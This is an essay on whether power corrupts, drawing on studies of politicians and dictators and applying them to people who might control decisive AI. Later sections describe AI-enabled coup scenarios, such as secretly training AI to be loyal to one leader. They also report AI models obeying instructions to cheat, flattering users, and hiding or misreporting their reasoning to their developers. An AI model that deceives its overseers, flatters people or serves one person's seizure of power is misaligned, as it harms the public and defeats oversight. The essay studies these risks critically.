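Small advantages can also build up over a career. If people with the trait are 1.2 times as likely as others to win each promotion, they are about three times as likely to win six in a row (1.2⁶ ≈ 3.0).

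Even with one post per 10,000 people and a correlation of 0.20, nine in ten post-holders would come from outside the extreme group. But one ruthless head of government can do more harm than thousands of ruthless shop managers, and so could one ruthless person among the few in a position to seize power with AI.

The calculation assumes that the trait is as useful near the top as lower down, which nobody has established. Good traits can also become more common at higher levels. Swedish members of parliament had more education, higher earlier earnings and better scores on cognitive and leadership tests than municipal politicians, who did better than ordinary citizens. But these are signs of ability, and an able politician may still be dishonest.

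### Village politicians in West Bengal

Politicians in office hold real power, but it takes care to separate the effects of the office from those of the person. Their conduct may get worse because their character changes, because their incentives change, or because they learn where the opportunities for misconduct are. Only a change of character clearly fits the idea that power corrupts the person.

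*Selecting the Best of Us?* (Chaudhuri, Iversen and colleagues, 2020) tested Acton's claim on village councillors in the Indian state of West Bengal. It compared 195 people who had just won a seat for the first time, 205 who had already served and 100 ordinary citizens. The newly elected had not yet taken office, so power could not have changed them. Everyone rolled a die 30 times in private and received five rupees for each six they reported.

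Honest reports would average five sixes. Citizens reported an average of 10.2, new politicians 7.7 and experienced politicians 8.5. Assuming everyone had average luck, citizens falsely reported about 21 percent of their other rolls as sixes, new politicians 11 percent and experienced politicians 14 percent.

Worse people were therefore not winning power in these villages. The new politicians were also more trustworthy than citizens in a game about returning money. This fits Keltner's paradox, in which better people enter office and then get worse, although even the experienced politicians cheated less than the public.

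The evidence that politicians became less honest in office is much weaker than the evidence that they started out more honest. A simple comparison of averages found no significant difference between new and experienced politicians, but one appeared when the researchers used another test or adjusted for age, education and other characteristics. The study also compared different people instead of following the same people over time. Of the 205 experienced politicians, 161 were leaving office because they had lost or had not run again, and they may have been less honest than their colleagues from the start.

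*Time in Office and the Changing Gender Gap in Dishonesty* (Chaudhuri, Iversen and colleagues, 2021), a later paper on the same politicians, found the difference only among women, with experienced women reporting more sixes than new ones. The experienced women were no less generous or trustworthy in other games, but they were more willing to take risks. They also expressed a stronger dislike of corruption. If office changed them, it seems to have made them bolder rather than less concerned about others. That fits approach-inhibition theory, but it is hard to see why a general effect of power would not appear in men.

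Chaudhuri and colleagues suspect that village politics attracts honest people because it offers so little money and such short careers. Councillors receive 1,000 rupees a month, only slightly more than the average participant earned in one research session. Seats reserved for women and disadvantaged castes also rotate, which often prevents incumbents from running again. Posts that offer more money and longer careers may attract different people. At higher levels of Indian politics, candidates with serious criminal records often win, partly because voters think they can get things done.

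### Narrow winners and losers in Zambia

Comparing politicians who narrowly won an election with those who narrowly lost is fairer than comparing politicians by experience, because the winners and losers were probably much alike beforehand. *Effect of holding office on the behavior of politicians* (Enemark and colleagues, 2016) made this comparison in Zambia, using games that measured reciprocity, the tendency to return favors.

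Election winners, who held office, reciprocated more than losers. In this study, unlike the Indian studies of politicians' wealth, both groups had the same choices, so the winners' greater opportunities in office cannot directly explain the difference. The study is better evidence than most that holding office changes how people behave outside it.

The change was not necessarily for the worse. Enemark and colleagues note that reciprocity underlies both bribery and ordinary bargaining between legislators. Chaudhuri and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that experience makes corruption more likely. That is plausible, since a bribe works only if the official keeps the bargain, but a coalition agreement also works only if its members keep theirs. A politician who has learned to return favors might be more reliable as a colleague and also easier to bribe.

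The comparison also has no neutral group, a common weakness of the priming experiments. Losing an election after months of campaigning might make people less inclined to return favors, so defeat could explain part of the difference.

### Brazilian mayors who cannot run again

Brazilian mayors can serve no more than two terms in a row. In 2003 the federal government began auditing how municipalities spent federal money, and Ferraz and Finan (2010), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used the audit reports to estimate the share that was stolen. That share was 27 percent lower under first-term mayors, who could run for reelection, than under second-term mayors. With average transfers of about $2 million, second-term mayors stole roughly $55,000 more.

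A second-term mayor has held power for longer, so this could look like gradual corruption. But Ferraz and Finan explain it with a model in which nobody's character changes. Some mayors are corrupt and others are not, and voters cannot tell which is which. A corrupt mayor in the first term behaves well if

*r* ≤ *δ*(*μ* + *E*)

*r* is what the mayor could steal now, *μ* is what the mayor could steal on average in a second term, and *E* is the value the mayor puts on being in office. The discount factor *δ* is less than 1 because later rewards count for less. Suppose a mayor could steal $100,000 now, expects to steal $80,000 in a second term, and values the office itself at $40,000. If *δ* is 0.9, waiting is worth $108,000, so the mayor stays honest in the first term. The same mayor steals in the second term because there is no re-election to protect.

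Good behavior in the first term is therefore only weak evidence of good character. If half of all mayors are honest, and 60 percent of the corrupt ones behave well to win re-election, the chance that a well-behaved mayor is honest is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), or about 63 percent.

Several checks support the incentive explanation. The gap remained when Ferraz and Finan compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who had as much political experience or who went on to win re-election. It also remained in towns where the incumbent had barely won or barely lost. The two groups did not differ in violations that voters would be unlikely to notice. If a second term had made mayors greedier or more skilled at stealing, those violations should have increased too.

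The gap was also small in towns with a public prosecutor or local media. This fits the laboratory evidence on accountability, but it is weaker evidence about character, because a prosecutor can deter both people whom power has corrupted and people who were always corrupt. Ferraz and Finan acknowledge that they cannot rule out some learning. Their study is still much better evidence that mayors respond to incentives than that power changes them.

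### Italian mayors who stay longer

In most countries with term limits, politicians in their last term have also been in office longest, so it is hard to separate the effect of time in office from the effect of being barred from running again. Italy introduced a two-term limit for mayors in March 1993 but did not count terms that had already begun. For some years afterwards, mayors with the same time in office could differ in whether they were allowed to run again. Coviello and Gagliarducci (2017) used this difference to isolate the effect of time in office in *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement*.

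One study examined public works auctions held between 2000 and 2005, in which firms competed by offering a discount on a maximum price. In towns where the incumbent had narrowly won another term, auctions attracted about 11 percent fewer bidders than in towns where a challenger had narrowly won. The winning discount was about 6 percent smaller, and the largest share of contracts going to any one firm was about 26 percent higher. The average project cost about €3,400 more, less than 1 percent of its price.

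Close elections are less convincing evidence here than in Zambia, because an incumbent who nearly loses may be one whom voters already doubted, while the challenger could be anyone. Coviello and Gagliarducci therefore also compared mayors first elected shortly before the 1993 reform with mayors first elected shortly after it. The earlier group could serve one more term, for reasons unrelated to how well they governed. In this comparison, an extra term reduced the number of bidders by about 17 percent and the discount by about 10 percent.

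Public works were also delivered about a month later for each extra term a mayor served, and experienced mayors paid more even for standardized goods and services. Both findings make it less likely that these mayors pay more because they know which firms do good work.

Coviello and Gagliarducci think the most likely explanation is that corrupt mayors need time to find contractors who will cooperate. As in the Brazilian model, nobody's character changes. Suppose a corrupt mayor has a 30 percent chance of finding a willing contractor in each term. The chance of having found one is 30 percent after one term, 51 percent after two and 66 percent after three. Corruption becomes more likely with each term, even though the mayor is equally willing throughout.

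If this is corruption, it may come from mayors learning what opportunities their office offers. The study offers no direct evidence of bribes. Firms might also stop bidding because they assume that a long-serving mayor has favorites, even if the mayor is honest.

Unlike their Brazilian counterparts, Italian mayors who could not run again did slightly better on some measures than other mayors with the same time in office. This may be because they had better prospects of winning another post, and so still had a reputation to protect. In Italy, 46 percent of them went on to win another post in the same town, such as a council seat. In Brazil, only 12 percent of second-term mayors returned as mayor at the next opportunity, and 9 percent ran for higher office.

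### Hubris syndrome

Some writers believe high office changes people much more than these studies suggest. In 2009 David Owen, a physician and former British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed that power can cause a personality disorder called "hubris syndrome". It has 14 signs, including excessive confidence, contempt for advice, recklessness, and a belief that only history or God can judge one's actions. A diagnosis requires at least three signs, including at least one of the five that do not belong to any recognized personality disorder. Unlike those disorders, the syndrome begins after people gain power and usually fades after they lose it.

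Owen and Davidson reviewed US presidents and British prime ministers over the previous century. They concluded that David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher, Tony Blair and George W. Bush had developed hubris syndrome.

The cases are striking, especially when colleagues describe a leader who once listened and later would not. But there was no comparison group of similarly ambitious people who never reached the top. People who become prime minister are often unusually confident already, and nobody measured these leaders' confidence before they took office. The diagnoses also rest on biographies and public records written by people who knew how each leader's career turned out. Chamberlain's faith in his own judgment looks like a symptom partly because his policy towards Hitler failed, and historians might have called it resolve if the policy had succeeded. Owen had also been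 a political opponent of Thatcher, which makes his diagnosis of her less reliable.

Even if the diagnoses are right, they suggest that high office rarely has this effect, since they apply to only five of the roughly three dozen leaders who held these two posts during the century. Time in office also does not distinguish these five well from the others. Chamberlain, one of the five, was prime minister for only three years, while Franklin Roosevelt, who is not among them, was president for 12.

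Peter Garrard and colleagues took a more objective approach in 2014, analyzing transcripts of Thatcher and Blair, and of John Major, who had no diagnosis. Blair used "I", "me" and "sure" more often as time went on. Following the same person over time is an improvement, but prime ministers may also speak differently later because they have more decisions to defend, and a study of three people can't show how common such changes are or whether power causes them.

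### What can dictators tell us?

Coviello and Gagliarducci cite a 2006 comparison of countries by Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat, which found more corruption where politicians stayed in power longer. But corrupt rulers can use stolen money to stay in power, so corruption may cause long rule as well as result from it.

The individual histories are even harder to interpret. People who seize power by force are usually willing to kill for it, so their later brutality is weak evidence that power changed them. Stalin organized robberies for the Bolsheviks and ordered executions during the Russian Civil War, years before he controlled the Soviet Union. The case that power corrupted Robert Mugabe is stronger but still uncertain. He spoke of reconciliation when he took office in Zimbabwe in 1980, and he ruled until 2017. But in early 1983 his soldiers began a campaign that killed thousands of civilians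 in Matabeleland. Power may have corrupted him within three years, or he may have been waiting until he was strong enough to use such violence.

Long-ruling dictators would also look worse than others even if power changed nobody. Lenient rulers may lose power before they can count as long-ruling. And a long reign gives a ruler more time to do something terrible. A dictator with a constant 3 percent chance of ordering a massacre each year has a 14 percent chance of doing so within five years and a 60 percent chance within 30.

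Dictators also face real threats. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and about two-thirds were removed by people inside their own regimes. A ruler who fears his generals may therefore be right about the danger. He also has trouble knowing which generals are loyal, because everyone has reason to flatter him. Kipnis's supervisors had a milder version of this problem when they could not tell willing workers from frightened ones.

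A purge in these conditions may come from fear, much as insecure leaders in Maner and Mead's experiments sidelined their most skilled subordinates. Fear doesn't excuse the purge, and a decent person might resign or flee instead. But the cruelty of dictators is weak evidence about what absolute power does to people, because very few dictators have been safe enough to have it.

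## Which findings carry over to people who control decisive AI?

Dictators are rarely safe because they need other people, who can refuse orders or turn against them. *Decisive AI capability*, meaning AI strong enough that whoever directs it could override everyone else's resistance, would end that need. Nobody has held such power, so nobody has studied what it does to people. But researchers have studied many of the conditions it would change, such as whether anyone can punish the person in charge.

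### Who might hold such control?

Forethought is a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that the people most likely to use AI to seize control of a state are leaders of the top AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

The main argument is that AI could end a ruler's dependence on other people. Today even a dictator relies on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. If AI systems and robots did that work and obeyed one person, that ruler would no longer have to win anyone's support. Strikes would lose their force because the ruler would not need the strikers. The ruler could eventually replace even the allies who had helped in a coup.

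A head of state might gain control of decisive AI by insisting that military AI obey the commander-in-chief, with no clear rule for illegal orders. The head of an AI company might secretly order AI researchers to make the next generation of systems loyal to him, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors. Either might also keep the strongest systems for private use in planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design.

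These scenarios require much more advanced AI than existed in 2025, and some also require governments and armies to adopt it widely. A coup would be harder if several rival projects were about equally strong. In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, the forecasters at AI Futures Project guess that there is a 2 to 20 percent chance that a chief executive will use AI to become dictator, if AI systems do not themselves take over. The accompanying story assumes a power-hungry chief executive, and the team leaves readers to decide how doubtful that assumption is.

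Nobody is known to have decisive AI capability at the end of 2026, but only a few companies have the strongest AI. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have models far more powerful than those they have released, and that people inside them are debating whether to keep future models internal. That would give a few people the kind of exclusive access that worries Forethought. However, the same models have been hard to control in tests, and a model that deceives its owner doesn't give them decisive power.

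Several employees also told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. Power may have cut the executives off from their staff, but employees in many industries say similar things about their bosses, and the executives may disagree with them about the risks.

### Seven conditions that AI could change

The table matches each condition with the most relevant finding. The last column gives the likely direction of the effect on how power-holders treat others.

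| Condition | What AI could change | Most relevant finding | How solid it is | Predicted conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on others | Machines replace soldiers, officials and staff | Leaders in the Swiss money games took more when they gained followers and options | Moderate: real money, but a repeat confirmed only the effect of the extra option | Worse |
| Accountability | The holder may control the people and systems that investigate misconduct | Brazilian mayors stole less when they could run for re-election | Strong: audit data with several checks, and laboratory studies agree | Worse |
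| Distance from those affected | AI carries out orders, so the holder never meets the people they harm | Kipnis's supervisors with powers were less interested in meeting their workers | Weak: 28 students | Worse |
| Honest advice | AI replaces advisers who fear the holder, but may flatter | Flattering AI makes people surer that they are right | Good for confidence, mixed for decisions | Depends on the AI |
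| Security of position | Rivals threaten the holder at first, and later cannot | Leaders who wanted dominance sidelined skilled subordinates when they could lose their position | Moderate: many experiments, all from one research group | Worse during the struggle, unclear afterwards |
| Respect | People may resent someone who took control without their consent | People with power but no status chose more demeaning tasks for others | Weak: a barely significant result | Worse if others look down on the holder |
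| Group or single control | One person can direct work that once needed thousands | US Supreme Court justices reasoned in less complex ways when nobody dissented | Weak: a correlation, and about reasoning rather than conduct | Better if members can block one another |

The number of rows that predict worse conduct is not a reliable score, because dependence and accountability overlap a great deal. People whom a ruler needs can punish the ruler by refusing to help. Accountability deserves the most weight, since the evidence for it includes officials who stole real public money.

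There is almost no direct evidence on how a group that controlled decisive AI would behave. A committee of five would probably restrain its members if any one of them could halt the system and the others could not remove that person. A committee whose chair could change the access rights would offer little more protection than a single ruler. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup, and that governments buy military AI from several suppliers. Both proposals are meant to keep whoever controls the AI partly dependent on other people.

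### Cheating through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) also provide some direct evidence on how people behave when AI acts for them. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, they showed 597 people ten die rolls on a screen and paid them one cent for every point reported, so falsely reporting ten sixes would earn 60 cents. Some people reported the rolls themselves, and the others had a simple program do it. The last column of this table gives the percentage who would have counted as honest if everyone had chosen settings at random.

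| How people reported | What they had to do | Honest (percent) | Honest by random choice (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | Enter each number | 95 | Almost 0 |
| By rules | State what the program should report for each possible roll | 75 | Almost 0 |
| By examples | Choose one of three sets of training data | 50 | 33 |
| By goal | Set a seven-notch dial between accuracy and profit | 15 | 14 |

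The 15 percent figure is the most dramatic but the hardest to interpret. Only one of the seven notches counted as honest, so people who turned the dial without much thought would have produced about the same figure. The result for rules is better evidence, because people had to specify a false number to cheat. Honesty still fell by 20 percentage points, which the researchers had not expected. A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, found similar percentages among those who delegated.

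A later study comes closer to a ruler's situation because it compared machine subordinates with human ones. Its 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a person and a machine, and they did not ask the machine to cheat significantly more often than they asked the person. The difference was small in a similar experiment on taxes, where people intended machines to declare 82.9 percent of their income and human agents to declare 85.0 percent.

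The subordinates differed much more. Across the two experiments, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Four AI models carried out about 95 percent of them in the dice experiment and 60 percent in the tax experiment. A leader who gave the same dishonest orders to AI models would therefore have been obeyed at least one and a half times as often.

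This supports Forethought's argument about loyal workforces. A leader whose character and goals stay the same can still do more harm because fewer subordinates refuse his orders.

The four models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Köbis and colleagues also found that the models cheated less when each request ended with an explicit ban. But someone who controls an AI company may be able to remove such bans or train a model that ignores them. Refusals built into AI will restrain the person at the top only if that person cannot change them alone.

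Other evidence on delegation is mixed. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) cites research in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a person. It also cites an experiment in which people tended to choose human agents who would give the least to others on their behalf. But its own experiment found that people cooperated more in a group dilemma when they delegated to artificial agents. Delegation seems to help people do what they want at a distance, which sometimes includes cooperating.

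### Advice that flatters

An AI adviser has no career to protect, so it could be more honest with a ruler than frightened officials are. But AI models often agree with users too readily or flatter them, which researchers call *sycophancy*.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering AI or a franker one. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the flattering AI felt 1.03 points more in the right (interval 0.81 to 1.26) and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship (0.22 to 0.75). Participants also trusted the flattering AI more.

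In a 2025 preprint of the same research, Cheng and colleagues report that the flattering AI mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often. A user of such an AI could neglect other people's perspectives without becoming less able to understand them or less interested in them, because the AI brings them up less.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a 2025 paper by Rathje and colleagues, reports that flattering chatbots made people more certain of their views and more likely to rate themselves as better than average. Participants also saw these chatbots as unbiased. Flattering AI might therefore raise people's opinion of themselves much as Kipnis expected power to, even if they have no power.

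*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) explains how flattery can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose a ruler thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the public supports a plan. An honest adviser would report good news 80 percent of the time if the public did support it, and 30 percent of the time if it did not, so each good report should multiply the odds of support by 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7. An adviser who reports good news every time provides no information, but if the ruler believes this adviser is honest, three reports will raise the ruler's estimate from 60 percent to 80, then 91, then 97.

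To test the idea, Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out the hidden rule behind the numbers 2, 4 and 6, which was that all three were even. Participants stated their best guess, and an AI then showed them another example. With an ordinary chatbot, 5.9 percent found the rule, compared with 29.5 percent when the examples came from a random list. The ordinary chatbot also left people more confident. But the experiment had no group without AI, and people who choose their own examples also often look for ones that fit their guess. The experiment therefore shows that unbiased examples would help, but not that AI makes people worse at the task than they would be alone.

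Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include such a group. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, including investments, forecasts and gifts of money. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then consulted an ordinary AI, consulted a more flattering one, or decided without AI. The ordinary AI gave 63 percent more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Even so, it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Most of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed had predicted that it would move those choices further apart.

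Extra flattery weakened this effect but did not reverse it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, while still learning from the facts and counterarguments. In the example above, a ruler who knew the adviser always brought good news would stay at 60 percent.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering AI with a frank one, while Conlon and Schwardmann mainly compared AI advice with no advice. In both studies, more flattery made things worse. The effect on a ruler therefore depends partly on whom the AI replaces. A mildly flattering AI might be better than ministers who are afraid to speak, but worse than colleagues who can argue and resign.

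None of these experiments gave the users power. Someone who controls an AI project could order the AI to be frank, or could gradually select versions that are pleasant to talk to. Even a sincere order might not be enough. According to Mills, researchers say the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or given false accounts of it.

### From an hour in a laboratory to control of a country

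Most participants in experiments on power have been students or online volunteers. Their power lasted about an hour and involved a few dollars. Decisive AI could give someone power over millions of people for decades, and perhaps no one could take it back.

Experiments provide little evidence about how an effect grows between a few followers and 300 million. In the Swiss experiment, an estimated 39 percent of leaders with one follower and three options chose selfishly, compared with 61 percent of those with three followers. A straight line through those two points would pass 100 percent by the seventh follower, so the effect must level off somewhere, but we can't tell from these numbers whether it would do so at, say, 65 percent or 95 percent.

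People in laboratory experiments also face restraints that decisive AI might remove. A "dictator" in an economic game can take only what the rules allow, the experimenter can stop the session, and the police would deal with anyone who attacked another player. Experiments may therefore underestimate how much harm people would do without these restraints. They may also overestimate it, because people who take $5 from a stranger in a game might hesitate to ruin someone's life.

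Another problem is that experiments measure averages. A small average effect can matter across thousands of workplaces, but it is almost no help in predicting what one person in control of decisive AI will do.

The finding that carries over best is that people behave worse when nobody can hold them to account. Studies have found this in the laboratory and in government, among students and experienced politicians, and with small and large sums of money. The obvious explanation is that fear of punishment restrains people, which doesn't depend on the stakes being small. A particular person who controlled decisive AI might still behave well, but everyone else would be relying on that person's character, which would be hard to judge in advance.

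The claim that people take more when they have more opportunity also carries over reasonably well, since the evidence on Indian politicians' wealth supports it outside the laboratory. The claim that obedient machines remove a restraint does too, provided the machines really are obedient. Both claims concern what people are able to do, so they apply even if power never changes anyone's character.

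Claims about subtler changes in the mind do not carry over to people who control decisive AI. If writing about power for a few minutes does not reliably change how people read a sarcastic message, it is no guide to what years of supremacy would do. The findings on respect are too weak to predict how a ruler would behave, and so are the more hopeful findings. People who feel powerful may be a little more generous in an anonymous game, but that is no reason to trust them with a robot army.

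The evidence on flattering AI partly carries over. It is recent, the samples are fairly large, and a ruler might use the same kind of AI adviser as everyone else. But most participants had only a few short conversations with the AI. Over several years, a ruler might learn to discount the flattery or lose touch with anyone who could correct it.

### What AI leaders have said about one another

Some people who might one day control decisive AI have already discussed whether to trust one another with it. In September 2017, OpenAI's founders were negotiating over who would control a planned for-profit company. Elon Musk proposed a structure that would give him control at first, although he said this would change quickly as the board grew.

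Ilya Sutskever then emailed Musk and Sam Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, in a message OpenAI (2024) later published. He wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Sutskever and Brockman objected that Musk's plan could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They added that Musk feared such a dictatorship under Demis Hassabis, who led the rival company DeepMind, and that they did too.

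In the email, Sutskever and Brockman also said they did not understand why Altman wanted so much to be chief executive, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation. But they praised him as a counterbalance to Musk, which is an argument for group control from people who had experienced it.

They admitted they had kept quiet about these concerns for fear of damaging the relationship or losing Musk and Altman as partners. They had also let the hope of financial gain distract them from the question of control. This is only one episode, but it shows how a powerful person can miss out on honest advice without threatening anybody. Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to staying.

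OpenAI published the emails while Musk was suing it, so it had an interest in making him look dangerous. At the 2026 trial, Musk and Altman both said they opposed any one person controlling AGI, and ABC News reported that each side accused the other of seeking that control. Altman testified that no one should have such control "no matter how good their intents are" (Click2Houston, 2026).

Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports Altman's account that Musk claimed to want control of OpenAI only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so. Altman also recalled Musk suggesting that control might pass to his children. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's honesty using testimony from former OpenAI figures, including Sutskever.

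AI leaders have since made similar statements outside court. In August 2026, TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* reported that Altman was worried about a few powerful players controlling AI. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Amodei was writing about rule by machines, but democratic control would also limit the machines' owners.

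Accusations between rivals in a lawsuit are poor evidence about anyone's character. Promises to share power are also weak evidence of what someone will do after gaining it. Most leaders in the Swiss experiment broke the standard they had endorsed. Sutskever and Brockman likewise worried in 2017 that Musk would keep absolute control "despite current intent to the contrary".

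## Would power that nobody can challenge make its holder better or worse?

In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman did not want any one person to have absolute control of AGI. Seth Herd, an AI alignment researcher, suspects that such control would make most people better. In 2026 he debated the idea with a user called cousin_it on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. They exchanged and revised drafts privately for about a month, then published their final statements together, and Herd also posted a longer essay.

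The debate is about *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than any person, and assumes that it obeys its owner. Both writers would prefer that nobody built it, or that it followed human morality instead of one person's orders. They disagree about whether it would be safer for a few people or many to control it if someone builds it anyway.

### Why might secure power improve people?

Herd starts from the claim that no ruler's power has ever been secure. Many monarchs knew that if they lost the throne, their enemies might torture and kill them and their families. Rulers also needed other people's land and labor, and made terrible decisions because officials misled them. One Soviet party chief promised Khrushchev that his region would triple its meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered that production later collapsed. Herd thinks fear, rivalry, greed and bad information explain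 far more of the harm rulers have done than cruelty does.

Herd writes that "secure power probably purifies". A ruler with a loyal superintelligence and no rivals would have nobody to fear and no need to exploit anyone. The ruler could make every subject rich with one instruction while giving up almost nothing, and the AI would answer any question honestly. Herd believes most people wish others more good than harm, so most would be kind in this position. He also believes that character changes with circumstances, and that someone who heard criticism from a position of safety for decades or centuries would grow wiser.

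He sometimes uses "purifies" to mean that a decent person becomes more decent, and sometimes to mean that a person's beliefs and values become more consistent. He admits that the second change would be very bad if those values were bad overall. The idea therefore offers hope only about people who start out reasonably good.

If one person gained lasting control of superintelligence, Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 percent and the chance that this person would be truly horrible at 1 to 10 percent. These ranges leave little room for the other dangers he lists, such as a well-meaning ruler who never accepts that the suffering of conscious AI matters. If the chance of a horrible ruler were 5 percent and the other dangers added 10 percentage points, the chance of a good outcome would be 85 percent, below his range.

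Herd does not present the figures as precise. He says he has spent limited time on the question and calls the matter "far too uncertain to bet the future on".

### An overlord who needs nobody

cousin_it argues that subjects have usually suffered more when their rulers were less accountable. King Leopold II treated Belgians well while his regime in the Congo committed atrocities. This is a useful comparison because the ruler's character was the same in both places. In Belgium he was a constitutional monarch with a parliament, but he ran the Congo as his private possession. The Congo also had rubber, however, and Herd blames the rubber trade.

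According to cousin_it, people would not be safe even if the ruler had no use for their labor. The early United States did not need Native Americans' labor, and it treated them terribly. Herd replies that the settlers wanted land, and that a ruler with whole galaxies to use would not need anyone else's. That answers the worry about greed, but a ruler with no reason to rob people may still not want to keep them around. cousin_it suggests that such a ruler might create new creatures he liked better.

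Oil-rich states are a partial test. *Extreme power concentration*, a LessWrong post, predicts that AI will make many governments resemble them, because governments would rely less on income tax. It notes that such states usually have poor political records. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits but little say in government, so a ruler who doesn't depend on taxpayers can be generous without sharing power. But these monarchs still need allies, relatives and foreign workers, so they are far less secure than the ruler Herd imagines.

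cousin_it also fears a well-meaning ruler who imposes a religion or an ideology on everyone. Ideology is the most serious omission from Herd's list of causes. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* identifies fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. Those ten killed 181 million people, out of 266 million killed in all atrocities with more than 100,000 deaths.

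That count leaves out accidental famines. Herd includes them and thinks they killed at least ten times as many people under dictatorships as malice did. This can be true only if "malice" means cruelty for its own sake, because if it covered all deliberate mass killing, famines would have to have killed well over a billion people.

A ruler with perfect information might give up beliefs that rest on factual mistakes. Leader Maynard (2022), in *Ideology and Mass Killing*, connects mass killing to "radicalized security politics", in which people come to see their victims as a threat. A ruler who knew he was safe would lose that reason to kill.

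But some people want wrongdoers to suffer because they think it is just, and no fact can refute that belief. Clare Harris and colleagues asked more than 1,000 people online whether, for example, they would create a system that made people who deserved it feel unbearable pain forever. Roughly 10 to 14 percent of American respondents and 16 to 19 percent of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed such statements. Agreeing with a statement in a survey is very different from creating such a system, and many might change their minds on reflection. Still, the result makes it harder to assume that only sadists would use absolute power to hurt people.

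### Comfort, admiration and flattery

Several readers of the debate doubted that safety makes people grow. One argued that comfort makes people complacent, because they often improve morally in response to hardship or discontent. This reader imagined a three-year-old who gets whatever he wants from the AI and never faces a challenge unless he asks for one. Few people would expect that child to become a good adult. An adult ruler would start with more experience, but could avoid challenges just as easily.

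The same reader pointed out that a ruler who lives for centuries has time to go wrong as well as to become wiser. Suppose that each year the ruler has a 2 percent chance of beginning serious moral reflection and becoming permanently good, and a 1 percent chance of changing himself in a way that rules this out. The chance that the reflection comes first is 2 / (2 + 1), or about 67 percent, however long he lives. Herd thinks few people would lock in their values, since that means giving up freedom. But a ruler could also close off moral growth by accident, for instance by making himself perfectly content.

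Another reader observed that many people who are physically safe still worry about what others think of them, so a ruler might want to control culture to stay admired. Herd agreed this was a concern, but replied that the simplest way to win people's good opinion is to give them good lives. He added that the ruler could have the AI force everyone to admire him, which "doesn't need to be very harmful in itself". This is hard to reconcile with his essay, where he calls direct control of people's thinking obviously evil and expects decent rulers to avoid it.

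The two debaters also disagree about flattery. cousin_it expects rulers to demand a "yes-man AI", and cites the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict what it does. Herd expects a superintelligence to be honest unless its owner asks it not to be, and thinks a ruler would find such a request harder to forget than ordinary self-deception. But he concedes in a footnote that people avoid those who raise painful questions, and that this tendency will lead rulers to ask their AI for flattery. Since people in experiments trusted flattering AI more than frank AI, cousin_it's prediction seems more likely to be right.

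### Who would end up with this power?

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that anyone who seizes control of the world is likely to have more "dark triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism) than average. He also grants much of Herd's later argument. People with these traits often mistreat others to get something, so a ruler who was secure and already had everything might behave better. But a wish for revenge or a taste for cruelty would remain.

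Davidson leans towards thinking that a takeover by a person would be worse than a takeover by AI, partly because developers train AI to be kind, while evolution often favored selfishness in people. Forethought presents this as a rough research note, and the conclusion depends heavily on guesses about how future AI will turn out.

In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026), Oliver Habryka takes a view closer to Herd's. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is what a person would want if they were much wiser and better informed and had no need to cling to power. Habryka argues that dictators commit many of their worst acts, such as crushing rivals and buying off cronies, because the job requires them. Commenters objected that some people enjoy dominating others and would be cruel in order to make their victims suffer. One commenter considered Putin with AGI a worse prospect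 than human extinction.

*Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a LessWrong post written in response, guesses that 5 to 50 percent of people would keep hurting others even when they felt perfectly secure. A commenter who shares Herd's outlook guessed that only about 1 percent of people, and about 10 percent of those who reach the top, have more sadism than empathy.

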